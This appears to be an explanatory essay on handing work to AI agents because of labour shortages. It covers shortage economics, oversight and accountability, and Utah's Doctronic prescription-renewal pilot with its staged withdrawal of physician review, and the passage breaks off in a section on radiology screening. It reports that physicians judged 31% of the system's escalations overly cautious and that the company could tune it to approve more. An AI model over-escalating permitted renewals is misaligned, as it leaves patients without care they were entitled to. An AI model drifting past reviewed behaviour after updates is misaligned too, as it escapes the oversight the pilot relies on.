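# Delegating Work to AI Agents Because of Labour Shortages: Oversight and Accountability

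## The argument from labour shortage and the terms it uses

Employers and governments increasingly hand work to AI agents, citing a shortage of workers or experts. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps and can take actions as well as answer questions. For example, an agent might read a patient's record, judge that a blood-pressure prescription can continue and send the order to a pharmacy. A chatbot that only explains what the pills do is not an agent. *Delegation* means giving another party the authority to do a task while keeping an interest in the result, as a clinic does when it lets an agent renew its patients' prescriptions. People have long delegated work to machines, but mostly to machines with a fixed set of actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents act on vague and incomplete instructions, so they have more discretion over how to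 do the job.

The argument from labour shortage has been applied to a pilot launched by the state of Utah, in which a system from the start-up Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for chronic conditions without a physician's signature. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reported the pilot alongside a forecast that the United States may lack up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. It also quoted the company's argument that a patient who runs out of blood-pressure pills and cannot get an appointment for three weeks may skip doses. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia executive says AI agents can help expand healthcare* (2026), an executive at Nvidia, which supplies AI technology, recommended specialised agents in response to a projected worldwide shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030. Neither figure measures how many prescription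 renewals in Utah go undone, which is the gap Doctronic's system would fill.

### Two meanings of shortage

A *labour shortage* can mean that fewer qualified people are available than employers want to hire at current pay, or that fewer are available than planners think a service needs. A hospital that advertises ten nursing posts at the usual salary and fills seven has a shortage in the economists' sense. A county with no doctor and no advertised post for one has a shortage only in the planners' sense.

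*Occupational Labor Shortages* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) gives the economists' definition of a labour shortage, which is a sustained imbalance in which employers want more workers than are willing to work at a particular wage, in particular conditions, at a particular place and time. If employers want D workers at the going wage and S are willing to work, the shortage is D − S. A higher wage narrows the gap because more people offer to work and employers want fewer workers.

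On this account a shortage ought to cure itself, and the puzzle is why some do not. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, gave the classic answer from the American market for engineers and scientists. Employers take time to learn that they must pay more, and more time to change salaries, so when demand keeps rising, wages chase it without catching it. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many linked occupations at once; a single occupation is enough to show the mechanism. Let X be the number of unfilled posts. The wage rises at the rate kX, where k measures how fast employers react. Each unit of extra pay closes m posts of the gap, and growing demand opens e new posts a year. Then

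dX/dt = e − mkX

and X, starting from zero, climbs towards e/(mk) and stays there. To take invented figures, suppose that demand grows by 100 posts a year, that employers raise annual pay by $10 each year for every unfilled post, and that each extra $1,000 of pay closes 20 posts. The shortage settles at 500. At that level pay rises by $5,000 a year, which closes 100 posts, exactly as many as growth adds. Such a shortage is real and can last for years, though it shrinks if employers react faster or if more people respond to better pay.

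Labour shortages are hard to identify in practice. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999) concluded that no data source measures occupational shortages directly. It also warns that vacancies alone do not prove a shortage, since employers have some vacancies even in a balanced market. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, studied four occupations for which the press or earlier research had reported shortages: home care workers, pharmacists, physical therapists and special education teachers. They found no shortage in any of them, though they did the study during a deep recession, which probably explains much of the result. Pharmacists had been in short supply a few years earlier, when grocery stores added pharmacy counters and pharmacies stayed open longer. Wages rose and posts became harder to fill before demand fell back.

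The figure of 86,000 physicians belongs to the planners' tradition. It comes from *The Complexities of Physician Supply and Demand* (2024), a report for the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), whose members train doctors. The report applies present patterns of care to the projected population of 2036 and, under varying assumptions, compares the number of physicians required with the number likely to be practising. The middle half of the results ran from a shortage of 13,500 to one of 86,000.

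The size of the projected shortage depends heavily on the assumptions. The association's 2021 forecast projected a shortage of up to 124,000 physicians by 2034, and the later figure is smaller mainly because the modellers added scenarios in which training posts for new doctors grow by 1%. They also modelled what would happen if people without insurance, or outside the suburbs, used care as insured suburban patients do. Under that assumption, the country was already 117,100 physicians short in 2021, or 202,800 short if differences by race were also removed.

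Government forecasts have moved just as much. *Physician Workforce* (2022), from the US federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), projected a gap of 81,180 full-time physicians in 2035. HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024) projected a gap of 187,130 in 2037, and its *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) projected 141,160 in 2038. The projected gap more than doubled and then fell by about a quarter, while the target date moved by three years.

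Arrow and Capron objected to this usage. In a passage that Barnow and colleagues quote, they wrote that people who say the nation has too few engineers for all it ought to do are really describing "a shortage of demand", because nobody is offering the jobs. In the late 1980s a US government commission on nursing also refused to define a shortage by clinical need, because it could find no objective way to measure such a shortage. Excluding need seems too strict as a guide to policy. A county without a doctor has a problem whether or not anyone has advertised a post, and Barnow and colleagues hold that society should ask whether it likes what the market delivers. But the planners' number depends on a judgement about how much care people should have, and anyone who cites the number accepts that judgement.

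Shortages also differ in whether people lack time or expertise, and this difference matters for supervision. A *capacity limit* exists where people can do the task but don't have enough time, as when a clinic's nurses are able to answer any message they receive but go home with fifty unread. An *expertise limit* exists where few people, or none, can do or judge the task well enough, as when only a handful of mathematicians can follow a new proof.

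### What else might close the gap

If employers cannot fill posts at current pay, the pay may be too low, but some employers are not free to raise it. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, limit what they pay for treatment, which limits what clinics and home-care firms can pay staff. The US armed forces are not allowed to pay physicians the market rate, so they founded their own medical school, which charges no fees and commits its graduates to years of service.

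According to Barnow and colleagues, employers respond to a labour shortage by recruiting harder, using overtime, lowering entry requirements, rearranging the work, buying machinery, training people, improving conditions, raising pay, contracting the work out or turning it away. The book lists these responses roughly in order of employers' preference, with machinery ahead of training and better conditions. An employer that says only an agent will do may therefore mean that it likes the alternatives less. Employers and trade associations sometimes gain from claiming a shortage, for instance when they want larger immigration quotas, and sometimes from denying one, when they are bargaining over pay.

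Governments can also admit more foreign workers or widen what existing workers are licensed to do. For American primary care, for example, the AAMC Research Institute compared HRSA's projected shortage of 68,020 physicians by 2036 with the agency's projected surplus of 74,770 nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can take on much of a doctor's work) and 13,190 physician associates. In a model the AAMC built with the research organisation RAND, moving work to these groups could meet the demand for primary care within a decade, but the gap in other specialties lasted at least three decades even when the shift went faster. HRSA counted 38.5% more nurse practitioners in 2024 than in 2020. Some professions, however, have made entry harder, and new pharmacists in the United States must now hold a doctorate.

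A shortage, even a well-documented one, is not by itself a reason to use software. *The National Physician Shortage* (2025) used both the AAMC and HRSA forecasts to argue for training more physicians. But training is slow. A new doctor spends at least three to five years in supervised practice after medical school, and some subspecialists spend up to eleven, so training more physicians will not help a patient whose pills run out this month.

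The kind of shortage also affects the *comparator*, which is what would have happened without the agent, whether a human decision, a delay or no service. For a patient who would have waited three weeks for a renewal, the comparator is three weeks without pills, not a careful doctor that afternoon. In the county with no doctor, the comparator is no service, but in the hospital with three empty posts it may be three nurses whom a better salary would have brought in, which is a much harder standard for the agent to meet.

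### Who decides the case

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, which makes it easiest to see whether an agent replaces people or helps them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe two opposing effects. Automation displaces labour by moving tasks from people to machines, while new tasks in which people have the advantage bring labour back. *AI and jobs* (2025) explains that in this framework firms assign each task to either workers or capital, and tasks move towards capital as AI improves or becomes cheaper. A job usually combines several tasks, as *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) also notes, so a machine can take over some of them and leave the rest to a person.

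Deciding the case is the task in the bundle that matters most for supervision. *Substitution* means that the agent does the task and decides the case without a person, as when software sends a renewal order straight to the pharmacy. *Augmentation* means that a person still decides each case but does so faster or better with AI. According to *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps* (Shryock, 2026), Tampa General Hospital and K Health plan a service of this kind for early 2027, in which AI collects the patient's history and symptoms and a physician then sees the patient. An economist would count history-taking there as an automated task, but a physician still decides every case.

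An example shows the difference. A clinic receives 150 patient requests a day, and its five nurses can handle 20 each, so 50 go unanswered. Two and a half more full-time nurses would cover the shortfall. So would a tool that let each nurse handle 30 requests, and a nurse would still decide every case. An agent could also take the 50 extra requests, but then no person would decide those cases. The tool and the agent produce the same output, but they differ in how many decisions a qualified person has looked at and in whether anyone can say why a patient got a particular answer.

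The contrast is less clear in practice. A nurse who goes from handling 20 requests in an eight-hour day to handling 30 has 16 minutes for each instead of 24. If the tool saves those eight minutes on typing and searching, the decision is as good as before. But if the nurse saves them by accepting the tool's suggestion without reading it, the tool is substituting for the nurse, even if the clinic describes it differently.

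### Oversight and accountability

*Oversight* is the ability to see what an agent does, judge it, and stop or correct it. A senior nurse has oversight if they can read the agent's 50 answers, recognise the bad ones and ring the patients. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls for real-time monitoring with the power to override, but notes that this is hard when agents work at superhuman speed and scale and some of them direct others.

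The clinic could check the agent's work in several ways. In *prior review*, a person approves each action before it takes effect, so a nurse would sign all 50 answers before patients saw them. In *sampled review*, a person checks a share of actions after they have taken effect, so a nurse might reread five of yesterday's 50 answers. In an *audit*, someone who did not do or manage the work examines records and results. For example, a pharmacist from another hospital might go through six months of the agent's renewals and look for patients who came to harm. The main purpose of an audit is to provide an independent check. Nick Leeson, whose hidden losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995, effectively controlled both the trading and the back office that processed it. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis (2026) uses the case to argue that the fault lay in how the bank supervised delegated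 work, not in delegation itself.

*Accountability* is an identified party's duty to explain what happened and bear the consequences, as when a medical director must tell a family why the agent turned down a request and may lose the job over it. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm, as when the clinic must pay a patient injured by a wrong dose. Either can exist without the other. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, so an injured patient may be able to claim compensation, but the policy does not provide an explanation of the decision. Spinellis writes that managers "delegate execution, not accountability". That leaves no one obviously accountable for 50 answers a day at the clinic, because the nurses never saw them and the vendor does not know the patients. Someone has to be accountable for them, but lawyers and philosophers disagree about what the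 basis for that should be.

### The argument in five premises

The case for delegating work to an agent because of a shortage needs all of the following.

1. Worthwhile work is going undone for want of qualified people. The main objection is that a forecast for a whole profession, or a count of vacancies, may show nothing about the particular task that the agent would take.
2. No other remedy will come in time. Against this, better pay and wider licensing can act sooner than training, and the party that pleads shortage may simply prefer not to use them.
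3. The agent does better than the comparator. The difficulty is that the comparator varies from person to person, so an agent that beats no service for one patient may be worse than a short wait for the next.
4. People can catch the agent's errors, or can tolerate the ones they miss. The objection is that those able to catch them are the people in short supply.
5. Someone answers for the errors. But a person who answers for decisions that he or she had no time to see carries the blame without having had the control.

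Evidence of a labour shortage supports the claim that work is going undone and, at most, part of the claim that nothing else will help. A clinic could prove that 50 requests a day go unanswered and still have no case for using an agent, because a pharmacist could handle the requests or because the agent's answers would be worse than a day's delay.

The claim that work is going undone is also hard to reconcile with the claim that people can catch the errors. The clinic has a shortage because its nurses have no spare hours. If checking one of the agent's answers takes as long as writing it, reviewing 50 answers before they go out takes the time needed for 50 requests, and the queue is no shorter. If checking takes half as long, the nurses can keep up, but only by handing over far more work. The agent must take 100 of the 150 requests, while the nurses decide 50 and check 100. Reviewing one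 answer in ten afterwards takes only about six requests' worth of nursing time a day, even if each check is thorough, but it leaves about 50 answers a day that no person ever sees. *Regulating AI Agents* makes the same general point, that the burden of effective oversight can remove the reason for using an agent at all.

The 17 software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) could often check an agent's work afterwards. This evidence is less encouraging than it looks because they had delegated fairly small tasks. Most also worked at well-resourced technology firms (12 of them at the same one), where a shortage of checkers would have the least effect.

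One way to ease the conflict is to follow Spinellis, who would give agents tasks that are bounded, observable and reversible and that have objective checks, so that a test catches the error or the harm stays small enough to put right. This is sensible and covers many renewals and much routine coding, but it excludes much of the work for which people most urgently claim a shortage. A clinic could also have members of another profession, such as pharmacists, check the agent's renewals. But pharmacists who are competent to judge the renewals could probably make them themselves, which would seem to weaken the claim that no other remedy exists, unless checking takes them much less time. Where the organisation lacks the expertise to check the work, extra hours do not help, and Spinellis advises against delegating important work whose quality nobody in the organisation can assess.

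Delegation can also reduce the supply of experienced staff over time. Boeing outsourced so much of its 787 airliner that it weakened its own ability to find and fix faults, and the programme ran nearly three years late. Spinellis expects something similar where agents replace staff, since an agent does not normally grow into the experienced employee the organisation will need later. Nurses learn to recognise a dangerous request partly by handling hundreds of ordinary ones. If a clinic stops hiring juniors because the agent handles the ordinary requests, some years later it will have more undone work to cite as evidence of a shortage and fewer people who can tell when the agent is wrong.

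## Prescriptions in Utah: physician review withdrawn in stages

Doctronic's renewal service opened in January 2026. Medical Economics reported that state officials described it as the first American programme in which an AI system may legally take part in medical decisions about renewals. Physicians approve every renewal at the start and plan to check less as evidence of safety builds up. Utah has since approved pilots by Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs; August AI, which plans to handle routine refills; and Nolla Health, which treats acne.

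Doctronic based its application on a shortage of doctors. Its proposal is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The company wrote that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and that some have no providers at all. This is a shortage in the planners' sense, and it concerns doctors in general. Doctronic also argued that renewals take up physicians' time, but it did not estimate how many go undone. More broadly, the founders hope that cheap computing will turn "an unsolvable supply problem into an engineering problem", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026).

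Utah had remedies other than AI. According to the proposal, the state had already extended prescribing powers to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants, though Doctronic held that problems remained. Since 6 May 2026, four months after the pilot began, patients have also been able to refill prescriptions for most ordinary drugs for up to two years. Sheard and Harvey (2026), in *August 2026 Utah State Newsletter*, expect this change to reduce unnecessary renewals, so doctors may already have fewer renewals to handle for reasons unrelated to AI.

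### How the system renews a prescription

The patient opens an account, and an outside identity service confirms who they are. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose from the picture. The software looks them up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician.

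Next the system takes a medical history, which covers what the drug is for, how the patient takes it, whether it works and any side effects. The history also includes allergies, new illnesses, related symptoms and any blood tests the drug requires. The system checks for interactions with the patient's other medicines and supplements. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or *escalates* the case, which means handing it to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the order and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Doctronic's *Prescription refills* lists a renewal at $4 and a video visit with a physician at $39.

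The system depends heavily on what patients know and choose to report. It can ask someone who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, whether they feel dizzy, but it cannot measure their blood pressure. A commentator pointed out to Drug Topics (2026) that a pharmacist can take that measurement.

The original list contains 192 drugs, from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners. The system may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug that the law restricts because people may misuse it). According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This last exclusion is not strict, because the memorandum proposes laboratory tests for patients on any of several listed drugs. The state has since removed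 flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

### The rules that Utah set aside

State and federal laws reserve prescribing to licensed professionals. In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend state rules for one company if that industry's regulator agrees. Under the agreement with Doctronic, the state's Division of Professional Licensing does not act against the company for unlicensed practice when its system renews a prescription for a listed drug. The division also treats the system as meeting several rules for remote medicine as long as it follows the agreed questions and escalation steps. Patients keep their right to sue. The waiver lasts twelve months from October 2025, and the office can end it at any time. Continuing it beyond the twelve months requires a new decision.

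Another of the waivers affects accountability. Every renewal is issued under the name of a licensed physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes these physicians as responsible for what the tool does and their licensing standards as unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, in which the state's licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician who has no direct contact with the patient and whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. This matters little while a physician reads every case. In the later phases, many renewals would carry the name of a doctor who never saw them, and the division has agreed not to discipline the doctor for that.

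### The three phases

For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians still review every renewal, but only after the system has issued it. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Some accounts understate the review in the second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, for example, gives the figure as 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

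Accounts also differ on when the first phase ends, and the state has changed the rule. The signed agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the old threshold was 250 prescriptions in total. Under the new rule, the office says, each group of medications advances separately, once physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The drug list has nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and drugs for mental health. If those are the groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last class advances.

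The new rule is an improvement. If 250 prescriptions had been spread evenly over nine classes, physicians would have reviewed about 28 in each, and a system that handled blood-pressure pills well could have advanced with little testing on blood thinners.

Testing a system on a set number of cases also requires deciding what result is good enough. Doctronic's agreement lists the measures, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no passing score. Legion's terms are stricter. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000. The system also hands over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thinking, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, and it may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics.

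### Results from the first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed that 9% and usually thought the extra information unnecessary. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

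Out of 100 requests, the system would recommend 72 and escalate 28. The first physician would approve about 65 of the 72 and question six or seven, and about two would still lack approval after the second physician reviewed them. About nine of the 28 escalated requests would not have needed it.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favour because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician might also have objected to some of the 65 approvals. The lower figure, 91%, is flawed too, because it counts every request for more information against the system, including requests that a colleague thought unnecessary. In slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the state told its medical board that clinicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each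 other.

Even perfect agreement between the physicians and the system could hide errors, because the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate using information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, both the system and the reviewer might approve the renewal because they lacked that information. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, made a similar objection in a letter to the board. It argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety and that an evaluation should test whether the system misses clinically significant problems.

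The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent evaluation. The results of the physicians' review are still more relevant than the 99.2% agreement with human clinicians that, according to Fortune (2026), the company cited at launch. That figure measures how often treatment plans matched in a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, not renewals, and Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors. In the same study, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases.

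After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents, and that the company's analysis rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. Physicians were approving every renewal at the time, so these results reflect the system combined with physician review.

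There is even less evidence of benefit. The office had anecdotes about service at all hours and in several languages, but it had put off most measurements of benefit until the later phases. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' repeat use was "off the charts", which suggests that they like the service but doesn't show that they would otherwise have missed their pills. Pavelle also said that "friction" accounts for about 30% of the problem of patients not taking medicines. That category includes being unable to afford the drug, which a quicker renewal does not solve.

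The results also don't show a saving in physicians' time, which was much of the point. In the first phase, physicians review 72 of every 100 requests and take over the other 28. In the second phase they still deal with all 100, although patients get their pills sooner. In the third phase they deal with only the 28 escalated requests and between four and seven sampled ones, if the system keeps recommending renewal at the same rate. Nearly all the saving comes from withdrawing review. It may be smaller than it looks, because an escalated request leads to a telehealth appointment, while many clinics approve renewals from a queue without one.

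That makes overly cautious escalations expensive, so Doctronic has an incentive to reduce them. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. In its data sheet, the state welcomed overcaution in a new system and expressed no urgency about reducing it.

### What the thresholds can detect

Suppose that the system makes an error in a fraction *p* of renewals, and that each renewal carries the same independent risk. The chance that *n* renewals contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve:

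*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*.

If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 1.2%, but they couldn't rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean about 100 errors in 10,000 renewals. If they found no errors in the 1,250 cases of the first two phases combined, they could rule out rates above about 0.24% with the same confidence.

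| Pilot | Approved before sending | All checked afterwards | Final stage | Error rates ruled out by a clean first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | Above 1.2% |
| Legion | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample, monthly | Above 1.2% |
| Nolla | 100 patients | 500 patients | Sample, weekly | Above 3% |

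These are best cases, because they assume that reviewers find no errors and miss none. Legion could pass its first stage with four disagreements in 250, which is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. Doctronic's first-phase agreement of 91%, or even 97%, would have failed Legion's test, but the two systems handle different drugs and the pilots may count disagreements differently.

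Physicians find errors more slowly when they check only a sample of renewals. If a fault affects 1% of renewals and physicians check 10%, one renewal in 1,000 is both faulty and checked. On average, they first see the fault after 1,000 renewals, by which time the system has issued about ten faulty ones. With a 5% sample, the lower end of the agreed range, they first see it after 2,000 renewals, about 20 of them faulty. With a 10% sample, they need about 3,000 renewals for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A fault in one renewal in 1,000 would take ten times as long to find, and some dangerous drug interactions may well be that rare.

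The review is also monthly, so a patient with a 30-day supply may have finished it before anyone checks the order. This delay could matter for a blood thinner, though hardly for a vitamin. Physicians would find serious faults sooner, in the same number of hours, if the sample included risky drugs more often, but the agreement specifies only a percentage of all renewals.

Changes to the software could also make the physicians' review out of date. The agreement allows regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes to train the system further. If Doctronic tunes the system to escalate fewer cases after physicians have reviewed 250, they will have checked only the earlier, more cautious version. TechTarget reported that the health-law scholar Michelle Mello has warned of this "scope creep", in which a vendor may be able to change a tool substantially once it is in use, without the scrutiny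 it received at the start.

### Renewing without full records

Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it does not reliably show why a doctor prescribed them or what has happened to the patient since. A full medical record might contain a kidney test result showing that a diabetes drug is unsafe, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone on an antidepressant, or a recent pregnancy. Critics therefore wanted Utah to require that Doctronic have access to such a record before renewing a prescription.

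In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that ordinary renewals often happen without full records too. Clinicians covering for a colleague approve requests from a queue with little individual review. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. Pharmacists in most states can extend a prescription based on dispensing history alone when they cannot reach the prescriber, and in Utah they can supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. Insisting on full records would hold the AI system to a standard that several existing services do not meet.

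This is the right kind of comparison, but the office admitted that there is little national data on how thoroughly clinicians review each renewal, so it assumed much of the human standard without measuring it. It also gave the best argument against its own comparison, which is that records matter most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, the kind of treatment Doctronic's pilot covers. A doctor in an emergency department can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. In chronic care, the question is whether a dose still suits a patient whose kidneys, blood pressure or mood may have changed.

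The office considered three policies: requiring a full record or a free telehealth appointment, leaving the pilot as it was, or making Doctronic recommend a record search or an appointment and note the reason if the patient declined. It chose the third. A strict requirement would have excluded some of the people the pilot is supposed to help, including patients without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22.1% of Utah's adults. The office also argued that a strict rule would add little safety, partly because physicians were reviewing every renewal in the first phase. That reason will no longer apply once the first phase ends, so the case for requiring records will then be stronger than it was in May.

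The office asked for more safeguards for several higher-risk drugs. Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the system should ask about bleeding, recent decline in neurological function, new painkillers and planned surgery, and escalate if the patient reports any of them. These patients should also see a physician after about 90 days, have a physician's review twice a year after that, and have current laboratory results on file. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, should see a physician after 60 days and then every quarter. These precautions are sensible, but they give physicians back some of the work the pilot is meant to save, and patients in counties without a doctor still need to find one.

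### Who would pay for a mistake

In its published terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed one drug every month at $4 would pay $24 in six months, so for most patients the cap was $200.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected that Doctronic was in practice exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed that the company delete the malpractice disclaimer without replacing it, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for renewals, and stop applying the cap to claims about renewals. Doctronic had malpractice insurance, but such a policy normally pays when the insured party is liable, so a disclaimer that a court enforced could have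 left an injured patient with little to claim from the policy.

The state appears to have won at least part of this argument. Its slides for the medical board list changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says publicly that its agreements bar companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and that each company must have insurance covering its AI, or self-insure, before enrolling patients. Neither document mentions the $200 cap, so it is unclear whether Doctronic still applies it to renewals.

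### The licensing board and the FDA

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board argued that at every refill a clinician must reassess the patient, adjust doses and check for side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without this review may spend months or years on the wrong treatment. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also rejected the idea that renewing prescriptions is low-risk administrative work.

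Much of the dispute is about that description. Doctronic's proposal calls renewals "repetitive administrative tasks", but it also promises a medical assessment that mirrors a physician's reasoning. Both sides have a point. The board described what a good renewal involves, while the company observed that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. If both are right, the system could be better than many current renewals and still fall short of the care patients ought to get.

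The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was checking every refill, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This answers the worry about patients in April 2026, but not the objection to the later stage, when physicians no longer check every refill before it goes out. The American College of Physicians centred its June letter on this objection, urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed them to be safe and effective.

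The board has since gained some influence. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor. The state has now set up a working group with the board and an advisory network that includes practising clinicians. But the board's role is advisory, and the office decides whether to move Doctronic to the next phase.

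Utah cannot waive federal law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and some medical software, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That enforcement decision does not settle whether such a system is a medical device that needs FDA permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised the same question about Nolla in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). She also asked whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe.

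### From renewals to first prescriptions

Nolla's pilot, which Utah approved in the autumn of 2026, goes further than Doctronic's because no doctor has diagnosed the patient beforehand. Adults with mild or moderate acne send pictures of their face and answer questions, and the system chooses from treatments pre-approved by the company. It can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

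A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. A rate of exactly 96% would mean about four disagreements in the first 100 patients, so that stage will probably reveal some disagreements but is too small to reveal much about rare mistakes. The shorter test is easier to defend for a skin cream than for a heart drug, since a wrong cream usually does less harm and a patient can stop using it. Physicians should also find a bad prescription sooner with daily and weekly checks than with Doctronic's monthly ones.

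The link to a labour shortage is less direct here. ASCO AI in Oncology connects Nolla's aim of wider access to the roughly one in three Americans who live in areas with poor access to health care, but that figure does not measure how many adults in Utah go without acne treatment. Nolla also hopes to free dermatologists to see patients at risk of skin cancer. That would be a substantial benefit, but it depends on how many of Nolla's patients would otherwise have seen a dermatologist.

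Neither August AI's refill service nor a newly approved Expect Fitness programme that designs pelvic-floor exercises had begun by early October 2026. For new proposals, the state now plans to add outside evaluators, whom the office must approve, to its existing reviews by clinicians. It will need them because it has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals, and clinicians, who are best able to judge them, are already short of time.

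## Radiology: replacing one reader or every reader

Utah's pilots take a physician out of decisions that one physician used to make, whereas European guidelines for breast screening recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) examine every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). A programme with too few radiologists can have one radiologist read most scans and use AI to choose which scans still get two. It can also let software report some scans that no radiologist reads. Only these unread scans are a case of substitution, because a radiologist who reads a scan alone still decides the case.

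### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

A second reader adds a lot of work for each extra cancer found. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a 2023 paper by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more cancer for every 2,300 extra readings. Their trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested whether software could pick out the scans that need two readers.

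Women who came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden entered the trial unless they opted out, and only 0.2% did. After a radiographer had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned each woman to standard double reading or to the AI group. In the AI group, the program Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for its risk of cancer. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists looked at each scan before seeing the marks. In both groups, radiologists could take a doubtful scan to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided whether to *recall* the woman for further tests.

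Early results from the first 39,996 women in the AI group show that the cancers were strongly concentrated in certain score ranges. Another 306 scans got no score and went to two readers.

| Score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
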